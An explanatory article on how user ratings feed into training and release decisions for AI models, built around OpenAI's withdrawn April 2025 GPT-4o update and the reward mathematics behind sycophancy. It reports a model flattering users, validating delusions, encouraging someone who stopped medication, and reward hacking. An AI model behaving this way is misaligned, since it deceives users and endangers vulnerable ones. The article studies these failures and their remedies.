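# Whether user feedback corrects deployed AI models or makes them drift

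## How feedback from users reaches a deployed model

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI run on large language models, which are programs that companies train first to continue text, using a very large amount of writing, and then to answer requests. A few users rate the replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, some complain in public, and most just keep using the assistant or leave. All of these count as user feedback, which companies use to find faults, to decide which version of a model to release and, in some cases, to train the next version.

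Updating deployed models with user feedback came under suspicion in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that was so flattering the company withdrew it within days. Whether user feedback catches such faults or causes them depends on how it reaches the model.

### Training, updating and testing

Pre-training gives a model its command of language and much of its knowledge. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal replies written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies to prompts, the developer's software scores them, and an update makes higher-scoring replies more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely.

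A score that training pushes the model to increase is a reward signal. OpenAI combines several, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written rules, and whether users like it. Nobody can rate by hand all the replies that training produces, so developers often train a reward model, a second model that predicts which replies people will rate highly, and use its predictions instead. In the simplest mixture, the total reward for a reply y to a prompt x is

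R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + …

where each r is one signal and each w is its weight. An invented case shows how much the weights matter. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for expected approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. If accuracy has a weight of 1, the frank reply wins as long as approval weighs less than 0.5. Above 0.5 the flattering reply wins, although neither reply has changed.

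OpenAI's account lists the kinds of signal it uses but not their weights. Meta has published weights for one mixture of signals in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, then trained three versions of a model with predicted user reactions weighted at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each signal had its own set of prompts.

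A released model normally stays the same until the company changes it, so a thumbs-up does not immediately change it. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly the model's first year. Engineers test many small changes to the training separately and combine them into one candidate. The candidate goes through automated tests, hands-on sessions with in-house experts (informally called "vibe checks" at the company) and safety tests, and then a small number of users receive it. The company can also act more quickly by editing the system prompt, a standing instruction given to the model before each conversation, or by restoring an older version.

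Other companies have a much shorter cycle. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor, a coding tool, turns its users' behaviour into reward signals, adjusts the model, tests it and deploys the new version, all in about five hours.

The trial on a small number of users is an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users different versions of a product and compares the results. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise similar, so a difference in their ratings probably comes from the model rather than from the kind of person who seeks out new versions. Meta compared its three versions this way, with at least a million prompts for each. An A/B test gives strong evidence about whatever the company chose to measure, but no evidence about anything else.

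### What users send back

Feedback is explicit when users give it on purpose and implicit when a company infers it from their behavior. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are the familiar explicit kind. Pressing either one lets OpenAI train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training in general, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic, which makes Claude, stores the conversation for up to five years, unlinked from the user's identity, and may use it for analysis, research or training.

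Meta AI also has reactions. Users can hold a finger on a message and pick a heart, and about 0.1% of the model's messages receive one. Han and colleagues class the heart as an implicit signal, although users usually give it deliberately. Side-by-side comparisons depend less on users choosing to react, because the product shows two replies and asks which is better. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* that ChatGPT showed such comparisons millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the preferences it distilled from them.

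Companies can collect implicit feedback without the user's cooperation. Cursor records whether the model's edits survive in the user's code and whether the user's next message sounds dissatisfied. Chat companies track the return rate, an engagement metric (a measure of how much or how often people use a product). OpenAI tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly because, according to its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), people return to a useful product. Meta counts a new user as retained if that person is active between the 8th and 14th day after first use. Return rates take longer to measure than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and are harder to raise with one charming reply. But people also come back out of habit or loneliness, and the return rate doesn't distinguish those visits from visits by people who find the product useful.

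Complaints are the least structured kind of user feedback, and they often arrive outside the product. For example, Fortune reported that users posted screenshots of fawning ChatGPT replies on social media in April 2025. Complaints are hard to count, but they usually include a reason, which thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings often lack.

### Alarm, gate and target

A company can use the same piece of feedback in three ways. The feedback can help staff notice faults in a model, help them decide which version to release, and serve as a target that the model is trained to meet.

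OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, contains a sample reply that can be traced through each route. In the version OpenAI (2025) published on April 11, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about fast food in a hotel room. The haiku doesn't follow the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables. One sample reply praises the vivid image without mentioning the syllables, and OpenAI labels it a violation. The reply OpenAI approves of also praises the poem, but mentions the pattern and suggests an improvement. A real user who got the first reply might be pleased and press thumbs-up.

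A thumbs-up on a bad reply doesn't alert staff, who look for trouble in thumbs-down ratings and complaints, and it makes the reply look sound when ratings are counted. Reading the conversation behind the rating can reveal the problem. For the research in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic used an automated tool to search conversations that users had shared through a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for cases where older Claude models had flattered them. It then gave the opening part of each conversation to a new model to see whether the new model would change course. In that project's training, a separate instance of Claude graded replies by comparing them with Anthropic's constitution, its written account of how Claude should behave. User feedback therefore helped expose the flattery, but the training didn't reward the model for earning good ratings from users.

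When developers compare two versions of a model before a release, each thumbs-up counts toward the version that wrote the reply. Even a small lead can be statistically significant. If users gave thumbs-up as rarely as they give hearts on Meta AI, two versions with a million replies each would collect about 1,000 apiece, and a lead of roughly 90 would pass the usual 5% significance test. The people who decide on the release see that lead, but they don't see the replies that earned the thumbs-up unless they look for them.

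In the longest route, users' ratings become a training target. Han and colleagues trained their reward model on a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt, the reply, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. They raised the share of hearts to 10% because the natural share was too small to learn from. In a dataset like that, the haiku conversation is one row labelled 1. If the user had received the franker reply, found it useful and moved on without pressing anything, the row would have been labelled 0, the same as a reply that was plainly wrong. The reward model learns what the rows labelled 1 have in common, so if many of them contain warm praise, warm praise raises the score. The assistant then writes several replies to each new prompt (four in Meta's set-up) and learns from the one that scores best, so the ratings also affect the replies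 given to people who have never rated anything.

The uses can overlap. Meta's reward model served as a training target, and Han and colleagues also proposed using it as a gate. Its average score on 10,000 fixed prompts would forecast how users would react to a new version. Such a gate cannot catch a fault that the model learned in training because it raised the same score. Han and colleagues advise using it only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

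### Sycophancy, drift and correction

Sycophancy means pleasing users with agreement, praise or validation when accuracy or their interests call for something else. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) excludes politeness, warmth, genuine agreement and appropriate empathy from its definition. Under that definition, a model can be sycophantic without saying anything false, for instance by giving groundless praise or not correcting a mistake.

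The clearest example of sycophantic agreement comes from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025). If a user believes that 18 − 12 = 6 and asks for the model's view, the model is right to agree. If another user believes that 18 − 12 = 5, and the model agrees even though it answers 6 when nobody has suggested a number, its agreement is sycophantic. The two replies could be identical except for the digit. Asking the question neutrally shows whether the model can answer correctly on its own, so that errors from ignorance aren't counted as sycophancy.

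Most questions in life have no such answer key. Anthropic's examples of sycophancy include a model that tells someone their partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing one side of the story. To find such replies, Anthropic used an automated grader to check whether the model was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. These are judgments of degree, so a count of sycophantic replies depends partly on who or what judges them.

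Drift is a change in a model's behaviour, over one or more updates, away from what its developer says it intends, and correction is a change that brings the behaviour back. Both are measured against a stated intention. Before the April update, OpenAI's Model Spec already included one on flattery, saying that the assistant exists "to help the user, not flatter them". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec is usually up to three months ahead of the models, so some gap between them is normal and only a widening gap counts as drift. The same article says that when training teaches a model something contrary to the Spec, the company may adjust either the behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec is sometimes right because the rule was mistaken, but rewriting it just to fit what the model already does closes the gap without correcting the model's behaviour.

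### A safety net or a source of drift

On the safety-net view, user feedback is the best way for a developer to detect faults. Real use includes cases that test designers did not think of and that, as OpenAI puts it, "only show up at scale". ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If each sent one message a week and users rated one reply in a thousand, OpenAI would receive 500,000 ratings a week. Developers can also reverse a bad release quickly. OpenAI needed only about 24 hours to restore the previous GPT-4o once it had decided to. Jackson and colleagues extend the argument to training. They accept that models engage in reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way the designers did not want, but argue that users who are trying to get work done will not tolerate it for long and will report each hack as a bug.

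The drift view holds that these same ratings reward flattery, because people tend to press thumbs-up when a reply pleases them. If the ratings decide which version is released, or serve as a training target, they would favour the more flattering version at each step, without anyone intending it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded part of this, writing that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The drift view also holds that each release with good ratings and no disaster makes it easier for the people who read the ratings to set aside the next warning from a tester. This is called normalization of deviance, the process by which an organization comes to treat a known departure from its own standard as acceptable because nothing has yet gone badly wrong.

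Much of the disagreement comes down to whether users can recognize a bad reply at the moment they react to it. A programmer whose code fails to run usually can. The poet with the pleasing review probably can't, and someone who has just heard that their partner is to blame may not want to. Jackson and colleagues write that climbing the reward makes a better model "if our reward truly captures what users want", and the drift view is a denial of that "if" for flattery in particular. Both views could hold in part. Ratings might work well for code and badly for personal advice, or be useful as an alarm and harmful as a target. The predictions therefore differ from one kind of evidence to the next:

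| Evidence | Safety-net view predicts | Drift view predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Training that gives user approval more weight | Behaviour improves by the developer's own standard, and engineers spot and fix the hacks | Flattery grows with the weight, though nobody asked for it |
| A/B tests of a franker version against a more flattering one | Users mark the flattery down | The flattering version wins |
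| Ratings and complaints in daily use | Faults that tests missed bring thumbs-down and complaints within days | Only gross flattery brings complaints, and the milder sort collects thumbs-up |
| Experiments on people who receive flattering advice | They notice, and trust the assistant less | They prefer it and want to return, even when the advice serves them worse |
| The company's conduct after an incident | It adds tests, heeds warnings and releases less sycophantic models | It returns to the same signals and comes to regard the remaining flattery as normal |

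## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on April 24 and 25, 2025. By April 29, it had withdrawn that version from all free users and was withdrawing it from paying users. Training on user feedback probably made the model more flattering, and positive feedback contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. After the launch, users' complaints exposed the problem.

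Most of what outsiders know about events inside OpenAI comes from two posts the company published on April 29 and May 2, and from a New York Times investigation seven months later, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

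### How HH won the A/B test

Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o for the April update, each with a slightly different training recipe. They wanted a model that was better at science and coding, and at vaguer things like intuition. Staff used the name HH for the version they eventually released. It combined several changes, and OpenAI named three of them: better use of user feedback, better use of memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations) and fresher data.

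In the update, OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an additional reward signal, but it did not explain how. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Nathan Lambert (2025), who writes a newsletter on how companies train language models, suggests that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the ratings. Reward models usually learn from pairs of replies in which someone has picked the better one. A thumbs-up applies to a single reply, so this reward model would have had to learn from replies one at a time, as Meta's did with hearts. Lambert considers this unusual but possible.

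It is unclear how new the signal was. On April 29 OpenAI described the ratings as something it routinely used to teach models to apply the Model Spec. Three days later it wrote that the April update had "introduced" a reward signal based on them. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, took this to mean that the company had never rewarded a model this way before, and called any use of thumbs-up data risky. Mowshowitz (2025), in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, quotes Lowe and reads the post the same way. Both of OpenAI's statements could be true if ratings had shaped earlier models less directly, for instance by helping staff choose replies for the model to imitate.

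OpenAI used offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts without real users, to narrow the candidates to the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. A small number of users then tried these in an A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

By April 2025 the return rate had become an important measure at OpenAI, which it had not always been. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said that when the company hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023, colleagues objected, asking why it mattered whether people used ChatGPT.

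The A/B test counted the same thumbs-up that HH's training had rewarded, so the good ratings were weaker evidence than they looked. The return rate was more independent of training, since nobody has reported that OpenAI trained HH on it. Lambert writes that people who train model behaviour at several companies don't have retention "remotely on their radar". He may well be right about training, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries's sources were describing the choice between finished versions, in which retention did count in HH's favour.

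### The testers' objection

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did the hands-on testing. A member told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH seemed off to the team because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI gave a milder account in its May 2 post. It wrote that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. It also wrote that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The two accounts are compatible if the Slack discussion never became a formal finding.

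The two possibilities suggest different fixes, though. If the testers had only a vague unease, OpenAI lacked a way to identify the problem, and a sycophancy test would provide one. If they had called the problem sycophancy before the launch, OpenAI lacked a rule requiring someone to act on the warning. In that case, it could also have launched the update despite a bad score on a new test.

The pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec already included an instruction not to flatter users. OpenAI's researchers were studying emotional reliance and mirroring (a model's tendency to reflect the user back), but that work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly looked for harm by malicious users, and the people HH flattered were not malicious. OpenAI also tracked deception and invented facts, mainly to measure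 progress. A sycophancy test would not have been hard to find. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists two public datasets for testing it.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update because of its testers' impressions, even though the update had good scores and a good A/B result. It launched the update, and later wrote that it had done so because of the positive signals from users and that launching was "the wrong call".

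Lambert has some sympathy for OpenAI's staff, who by his estimate had to weigh hundreds of signals, nearly all of which looked good. Models that feel slightly weird are common, and it is often hard to say what is wrong with them. If every hunch could stop a release, few models would get out. Mowshowitz replies that when a company's testers sense that something is off, the company should at least find out what it is before launching. He would let the testers block a release until someone changes their minds. That seems right to me, because reading a sample of HH's conversations for a few days would have been far less trouble for OpenAI than the launch was.

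### Four days in April

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on April 25 that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". OpenAI's release notes called the changes to the model's manner subtle and said they made it "more proactive" and better at guiding conversations. That sounds much like the eagerness to keep talking that the testers disliked, so OpenAI may have intended part of the result. Lambert reports that a surprising number of respected people in the field thought the sycophancy itself was deliberate. He instead attributes it to a simple error in training and evaluation. His explanation fits better with the fact that OpenAI had just written a rule against flattery and withdrew the model within days.

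A user complained on X one Friday that GPT-4o had been "feeling very yes-man like lately", and Sam Altman agreed the same day and promised a fix, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that he also admitted the model "glazes too much", slang for flattering users heavily.

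Over the next two days, users shared dozens of examples. One man asked ChatGPT, in deliberately misspelled words, to estimate his IQ, and it answered 130 to 145. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a screenshot in which ChatGPT enthusiastically encouraged a user who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet". Another user said they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them. OpenAI later acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

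People post the most absurd replies they get, so the screenshots don't show how common such replies were. The reporter whose article ran in The Star tried one of the prompts and got a more restrained answer, though OpenAI may already have changed the model by then.

OpenAI monitored HH for two days and concluded by Sunday, April 27, that it was not behaving as intended. Late that night staff changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they were trying to keep the service stable. On Tuesday Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users.

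### Where the alarm came from

OpenAI attributes its change of mind to early usage and "internal signals, including user feedback". It gives no figures, but the order of events suggests that public complaints came first. Altman agreed with a critic on X the day the rollout finished. The metrics that OpenAI could read fastest had favoured HH in the A/B test, and the company has reported no fall in ratings or return rates after the launch. Its first post thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this". Internal data may have confirmed the complaints by Sunday, but nothing published suggests that OpenAI first learned of the problem from that data.

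OpenAI's software can detect a problem with an update when the problem can be counted. In June 2025, the company withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, in less than a week because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. OpenAI had no comparable count of flattery in April, when it updated GPT-4o.

Users had also sent OpenAI a warning of sorts in March, a month before HH. Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails alerted the company to this new behaviour. But the senders described the conversations as incredible, and would probably have given them a thumbs-up if they had rated them.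 OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of distress.

Users complained about HH even though users had liked it in the test. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Nolan quotes, compared it to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that did well in taste tests and then caused a backlash among Coca-Cola drinkers. Piper guesses that users prefer a flattering answer when they compare two side by side, but find flattery unbearable when it is in every answer.

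This explains the preference for HH's replies better than it explains the daily returns, which should have dropped if people tired of HH within days. Perhaps most users never turned against it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that it was OpenAI's "most vocal users" who hated HH, and a small group can complain loudly while the average rating stays high. A longer A/B test would have caught the fault if Piper is right, but if the complaints came from a minority, a test that measured average approval would have missed it however long it ran. OpenAI has not published the length of the test or HH's ratings after launch, either of which would help decide between these explanations.

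### Rival accounts of the cause

The first explanation from OpenAI concerned the system prompt. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer there, wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had since found a fix. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) compares a leaked copy of the original prompt, which instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences, with the new one.

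An instruction like that could encourage flattery, but OpenAI replaced the entire model the day after changing the prompt and did not include the prompt among the causes it listed on May 2. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued during the rollback that a prompt could not easily undo sycophancy once training had put it into the model's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned.

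In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In the second, it wrote that each of the changes "may have played a part" and that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

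The employees who spoke to the Times were more definite. They said teams met at short notice on the Monday to review what had gone into HH, and concluded that the training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

These last three explanations all give users' approval a role, but they differ on how large it was. An ablation, in which engineers retrain a model with one change left out and measure the difference, would answer that. Suppose that HH scored 12 points higher for sycophancy than the previous version, on an invented scale. If the new uses of ratings, memory and data each added 4 points, leaving out the ratings would still leave a rise of 8. If the ratings added 10 points and the other two changes 1 each, the rise without the ratings would be only 2. The changes might also have reinforced one another, in which case the rise couldn't be divided into a separate share for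 each.

OpenAI has published no ablation. It wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. A change that made the model much more flattering could therefore have looked beneficial too, and perhaps more so than the others in an A/B test.

### The version that OpenAI restored

OpenAI rolled HH back to GG, the late-March version that HH had replaced. OpenAI described GG's behaviour as more balanced. But on the Sunday before the rollback, Altman had complained that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of those updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

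The rollback therefore reversed the latest step but left an earlier one in place. GG may not have been the first step, either. The late-March update came out on March 27, according to OpenAI's release notes, and Altman received the strange emails that same month, so some of them probably described conversations with an older version.

GG also counts against blaming thumbs-up ratings alone. If HH was the first version with a reward signal based on those ratings, GPT-4o had already become too flattering without that signal. Users' approval could have influenced the model in another way, such as through the side-by-side comparisons that the Wall Street Journal reported. In August 2024, OpenAI released an update because users tended to prefer it, though the company admitted that it couldn't yet tell them exactly how the replies differed.

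The cause could instead have been a decision by staff. In October 2024 Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, told the Financial Times that her team had tried to replace ChatGPT's preachy manner with a cheerier one and ended up with a model that was "maybe overly friendly".

Sycophancy scores for HH, GG and the version before GG would show how much each update changed the model's sycophancy, but OpenAI's two posts contain none. Outsiders may not have been able to measure HH. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that HH was available only in ChatGPT and not through the API, the interface that lets programmers send a model prompts in bulk. But The Decoder wrote that the API's label for the latest ChatGPT model still pointed to the most recent version, which would have made HH available there too. If Neowin was right, researchers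 could test HH only through the chat window, and only for a few days.

### What OpenAI promised to change

Most of OpenAI's promises dealt with the release decision. It said it would treat problems with personality, deception, reliability and invented facts as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the pre-release checks, give hands-on testing more weight and improve its offline and A/B tests.

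OpenAI also made promises that would help it hear complaints sooner. It might let volunteers try some versions in an "alpha" phase and comment before the general release. It had not announced HH prominently because it expected the update to be fairly subtle, but said it would now explain even small updates and their known limitations. Users can better identify what is wrong with a model when they know it has changed.

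The company was vaguer about training. It said it would refine its techniques to steer models away from sycophancy and was revising its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Mowshowitz looked for a promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal and found none. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, wanted the company to stop using rewards from users altogether. He argued that a model cheats on user metrics by manipulating people, whereas cheating on a maths problem produces an answer that doesn't hold up.

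Optimizing for long-term satisfaction might not have helped the people in the Times investigation who came to harm while returning to ChatGPT every day, often for many hours, because they might have looked like some of its most satisfied users.

### What one incident can establish

HH had good ratings and a good return rate, but OpenAI still withdrew it for behaviour that the company's own Model Spec discouraged. Those two measures therefore don't prove that a model is fit for release. User complaints led to the withdrawal, so user feedback doesn't always push a company towards flattery.

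This case is a poor guide to how often user feedback corrects models or makes them drift. The public heard about HH because its flattery was blatant enough to be funny. A version half as sycophantic could have passed the same checks without producing any widely shared screenshots, and GG was in use for a month before Altman publicly called it too sycophantic. One case also isn't enough to determine how much authority OpenAI's testers should have. They were right about HH, but it is unclear how often they had disliked a model that turned out to be fine.

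All the evidence from inside OpenAI comes from people with an interest in how the story is told. OpenAI chose what to include in its posts, and employees may remember their own warnings as clearer than they were. John Pressman, a commentator quoted by Mowshowitz, thought the May post gave too little detail to tell whether the launch was a minor slip or a "five alarm fire". Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification. It also asked who had approved the update, what the company knew about sycophancy beforehand and how HH had scored on OpenAI's internal tests.

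Some answers may still become public. On June 12, 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

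## Why selecting for approval can select for flattery

According to the drift view, ratings can favour flattery even if no user or engineer wants it. The mathematics of training shows when this happens and when the same ratings would make a model more candid.

### How a reward changes a model's replies

Developers seldom let reinforcement learning pursue a reward without limit, because a model that moves too far from its starting point can produce strange text that happens to score well. They usually add a penalty for leaving the starting model. Training then looks for the distribution of replies p that maximizes

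E[r(y)] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here r(y) is the reward for a reply y, E is the average over the replies the model gives, and p₀ is the starting model's distribution of replies. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p has moved from p₀, and β is the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Optimization multiplies each reply's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If β is 0.1, scoring 0.1 higher than another reply multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7, and scoring 0.5 higher multiplies it by about 148. A smaller β means stronger optimization, so 1/β measures its strength.

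Now let s(y) be 1 for a flattering reply and 0 for a candid one. As optimization strengthens, average sycophancy changes at the rate

dE[s] / d(1/β) = Cov(r, s)

Flattery grows whenever the flattering replies among those the model currently gives tend to score higher, because the covariance is then positive. If a share f of the replies is flattering, the covariance equals f(1 − f) times the difference between the average reward for flattering replies and the average reward for candid ones. For a given difference, a model that almost never flatters changes slowly at first, and the change is fastest when half its replies are flattering.

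The difference in average scores reliably determines whether flattery becomes more or less common only while optimization is weak. Suppose that 20% of replies are flattering and all score 1, while 90% of candid replies score 0 and the other 10%, which are unusually good, score 3. Flattery has the higher average, and at an optimization strength of 0.5 its share rises to 23%. At a strength of 2, its share falls to 4% because the excellent candid replies now make up most of the total. Similarly, if candid replies had the higher average, a few very high-scoring flattering replies could make flattery more common under strong optimization.

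Real training only approximates the formula, because reward models learn from limited data and engineers stop before the exact optimum. The calculations below therefore indicate the direction of an effect more reliably than its size.

### A small weight on ratings

In this example, the starting model flatters 20% of the time and β is 0.1. The primary reward is 0.6 for a candid reply and 0.4 for a flattering one. Users rate the candid reply 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. The developer gives the ratings a weight of w and the primary reward a weight of 1 − w.

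| Weight on ratings | Reward for candour | Reward for flattery | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 12% |
| 2/7 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 36% |

For example, at w = 0.4 flattery leads by 0.08. Its odds start at 1 to 4, and training multiplies them by exp(0.08/0.1), or about 2.2. That gives odds of about 0.56 to 1, or a share of 36%.

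The two signals cancel at w = 2/7, where training leaves flattery at the original 20%. At any other weight, training harder moves flattery further from 20%. Halving β to 0.05 lowers flattery from 12% to 7% at w = 0.2 but raises it from 36% to 55% at w = 0.4.

However, 2/7 is not a safe limit. Users compare a new version with the previous one, and they never use the starting model. If the previous version was trained without ratings, it flattered them 3% of the time, and a weight of 0.2 has quadrupled that rate even though candour still earns the higher reward.

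Part of the rise in flattery happens because the primary reward counts for less, not because of what users like. If the ratings are replaced with a signal that scores both replies equally, at the same weight of 0.2, flattery still rises from 3% to 5%. The April changes to GPT-4o may have worked partly in this way, since OpenAI wrote that together they had weakened the primary reward signal.

### How often reward models favour agreement

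A reward model learns to score replies from people's choices between pairs of them. The standard method makes the difference between the two scores equal to the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first reply. If people choose the flattering reply 60% of the time, its score ends up about 0.41 higher than the other reply's, since ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) connects this step to the covariance result. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The paper compares replies that endorse a user's false belief with replies that correct it. If people's choices fit the standard method, endorsing replies get the higher average score exactly when the log-odds of people preferring them, averaged over such pairs, are positive. In that case, weak optimization increases sycophancy.

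To measure how often this happens, the researchers used factual questions with some pressure from the user. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three openly available reward models then scored the replies. The supportive replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

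The instruction to support the user may also have made replies warmer or more confident. Shapira and colleagues did not control for that, so style may explain part of the gap. Companies often use larger, private reward models that could do better. On the other hand, most of the questions had checkable answers, which give people comparing replies their best chance of spotting a mistake.

A second experiment tested whether the gap predicts how optimization affects sycophancy. A different model wrote N replies to each prompt, and the reward model was used to select the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-N sampling. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

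People's preference for agreement seems to be slight and uneven. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how agreeable the replies were in three collections of human comparisons. In all three, people preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points among crowdworkers whose choices Anthropic had published, 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a set of judgments by annotators in five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

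On mistaken moral claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more when they rate replies to their own prompts, as ChatGPT users do when they give a thumbs-up. The Chatbot Arena result fits that conjecture, but the collections also differed in their claims and instructions, which could explain the gap.

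Even appropriate agreement in the data could lead to flattery. If most users in the data are right, a reward model may learn to score agreement highly, even with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a model on the human comparisons to test it.

### A penalty for agreement

The correction that Shapira and colleagues propose is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward whenever a reply endorses a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model more sycophantic than it was at the start:

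λ = max{0, β · log(m₁/m₀)}

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing replies, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting replies. Among all models that meet the limit, the penalized one is closest in KL divergence to the model that ordinary training would have produced. The penalty should therefore preserve as much as possible of what else the model learned from users' preferences.

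In the worked example with a weight of 0.4, the penalty λ is 0.08, equal to the lead that flattery had, and the share of flattering replies falls from 36% to 20%. With a weight of 0.2, λ is zero because the share is 12%, already below the starting model's 20%. The limit allows this even though it is four times the 3% rate without ratings. Reducing the share to 3% at a weight of 0.4 would require a penalty of 0.28.

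The penalty also requires software that can tell, during training, when a user is wrong and when a reply endorses the error. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a neutral reply can be hard to distinguish from soft agreement. Training against an imperfect detector would reward flattery that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their penalty in a full training run. They cite work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

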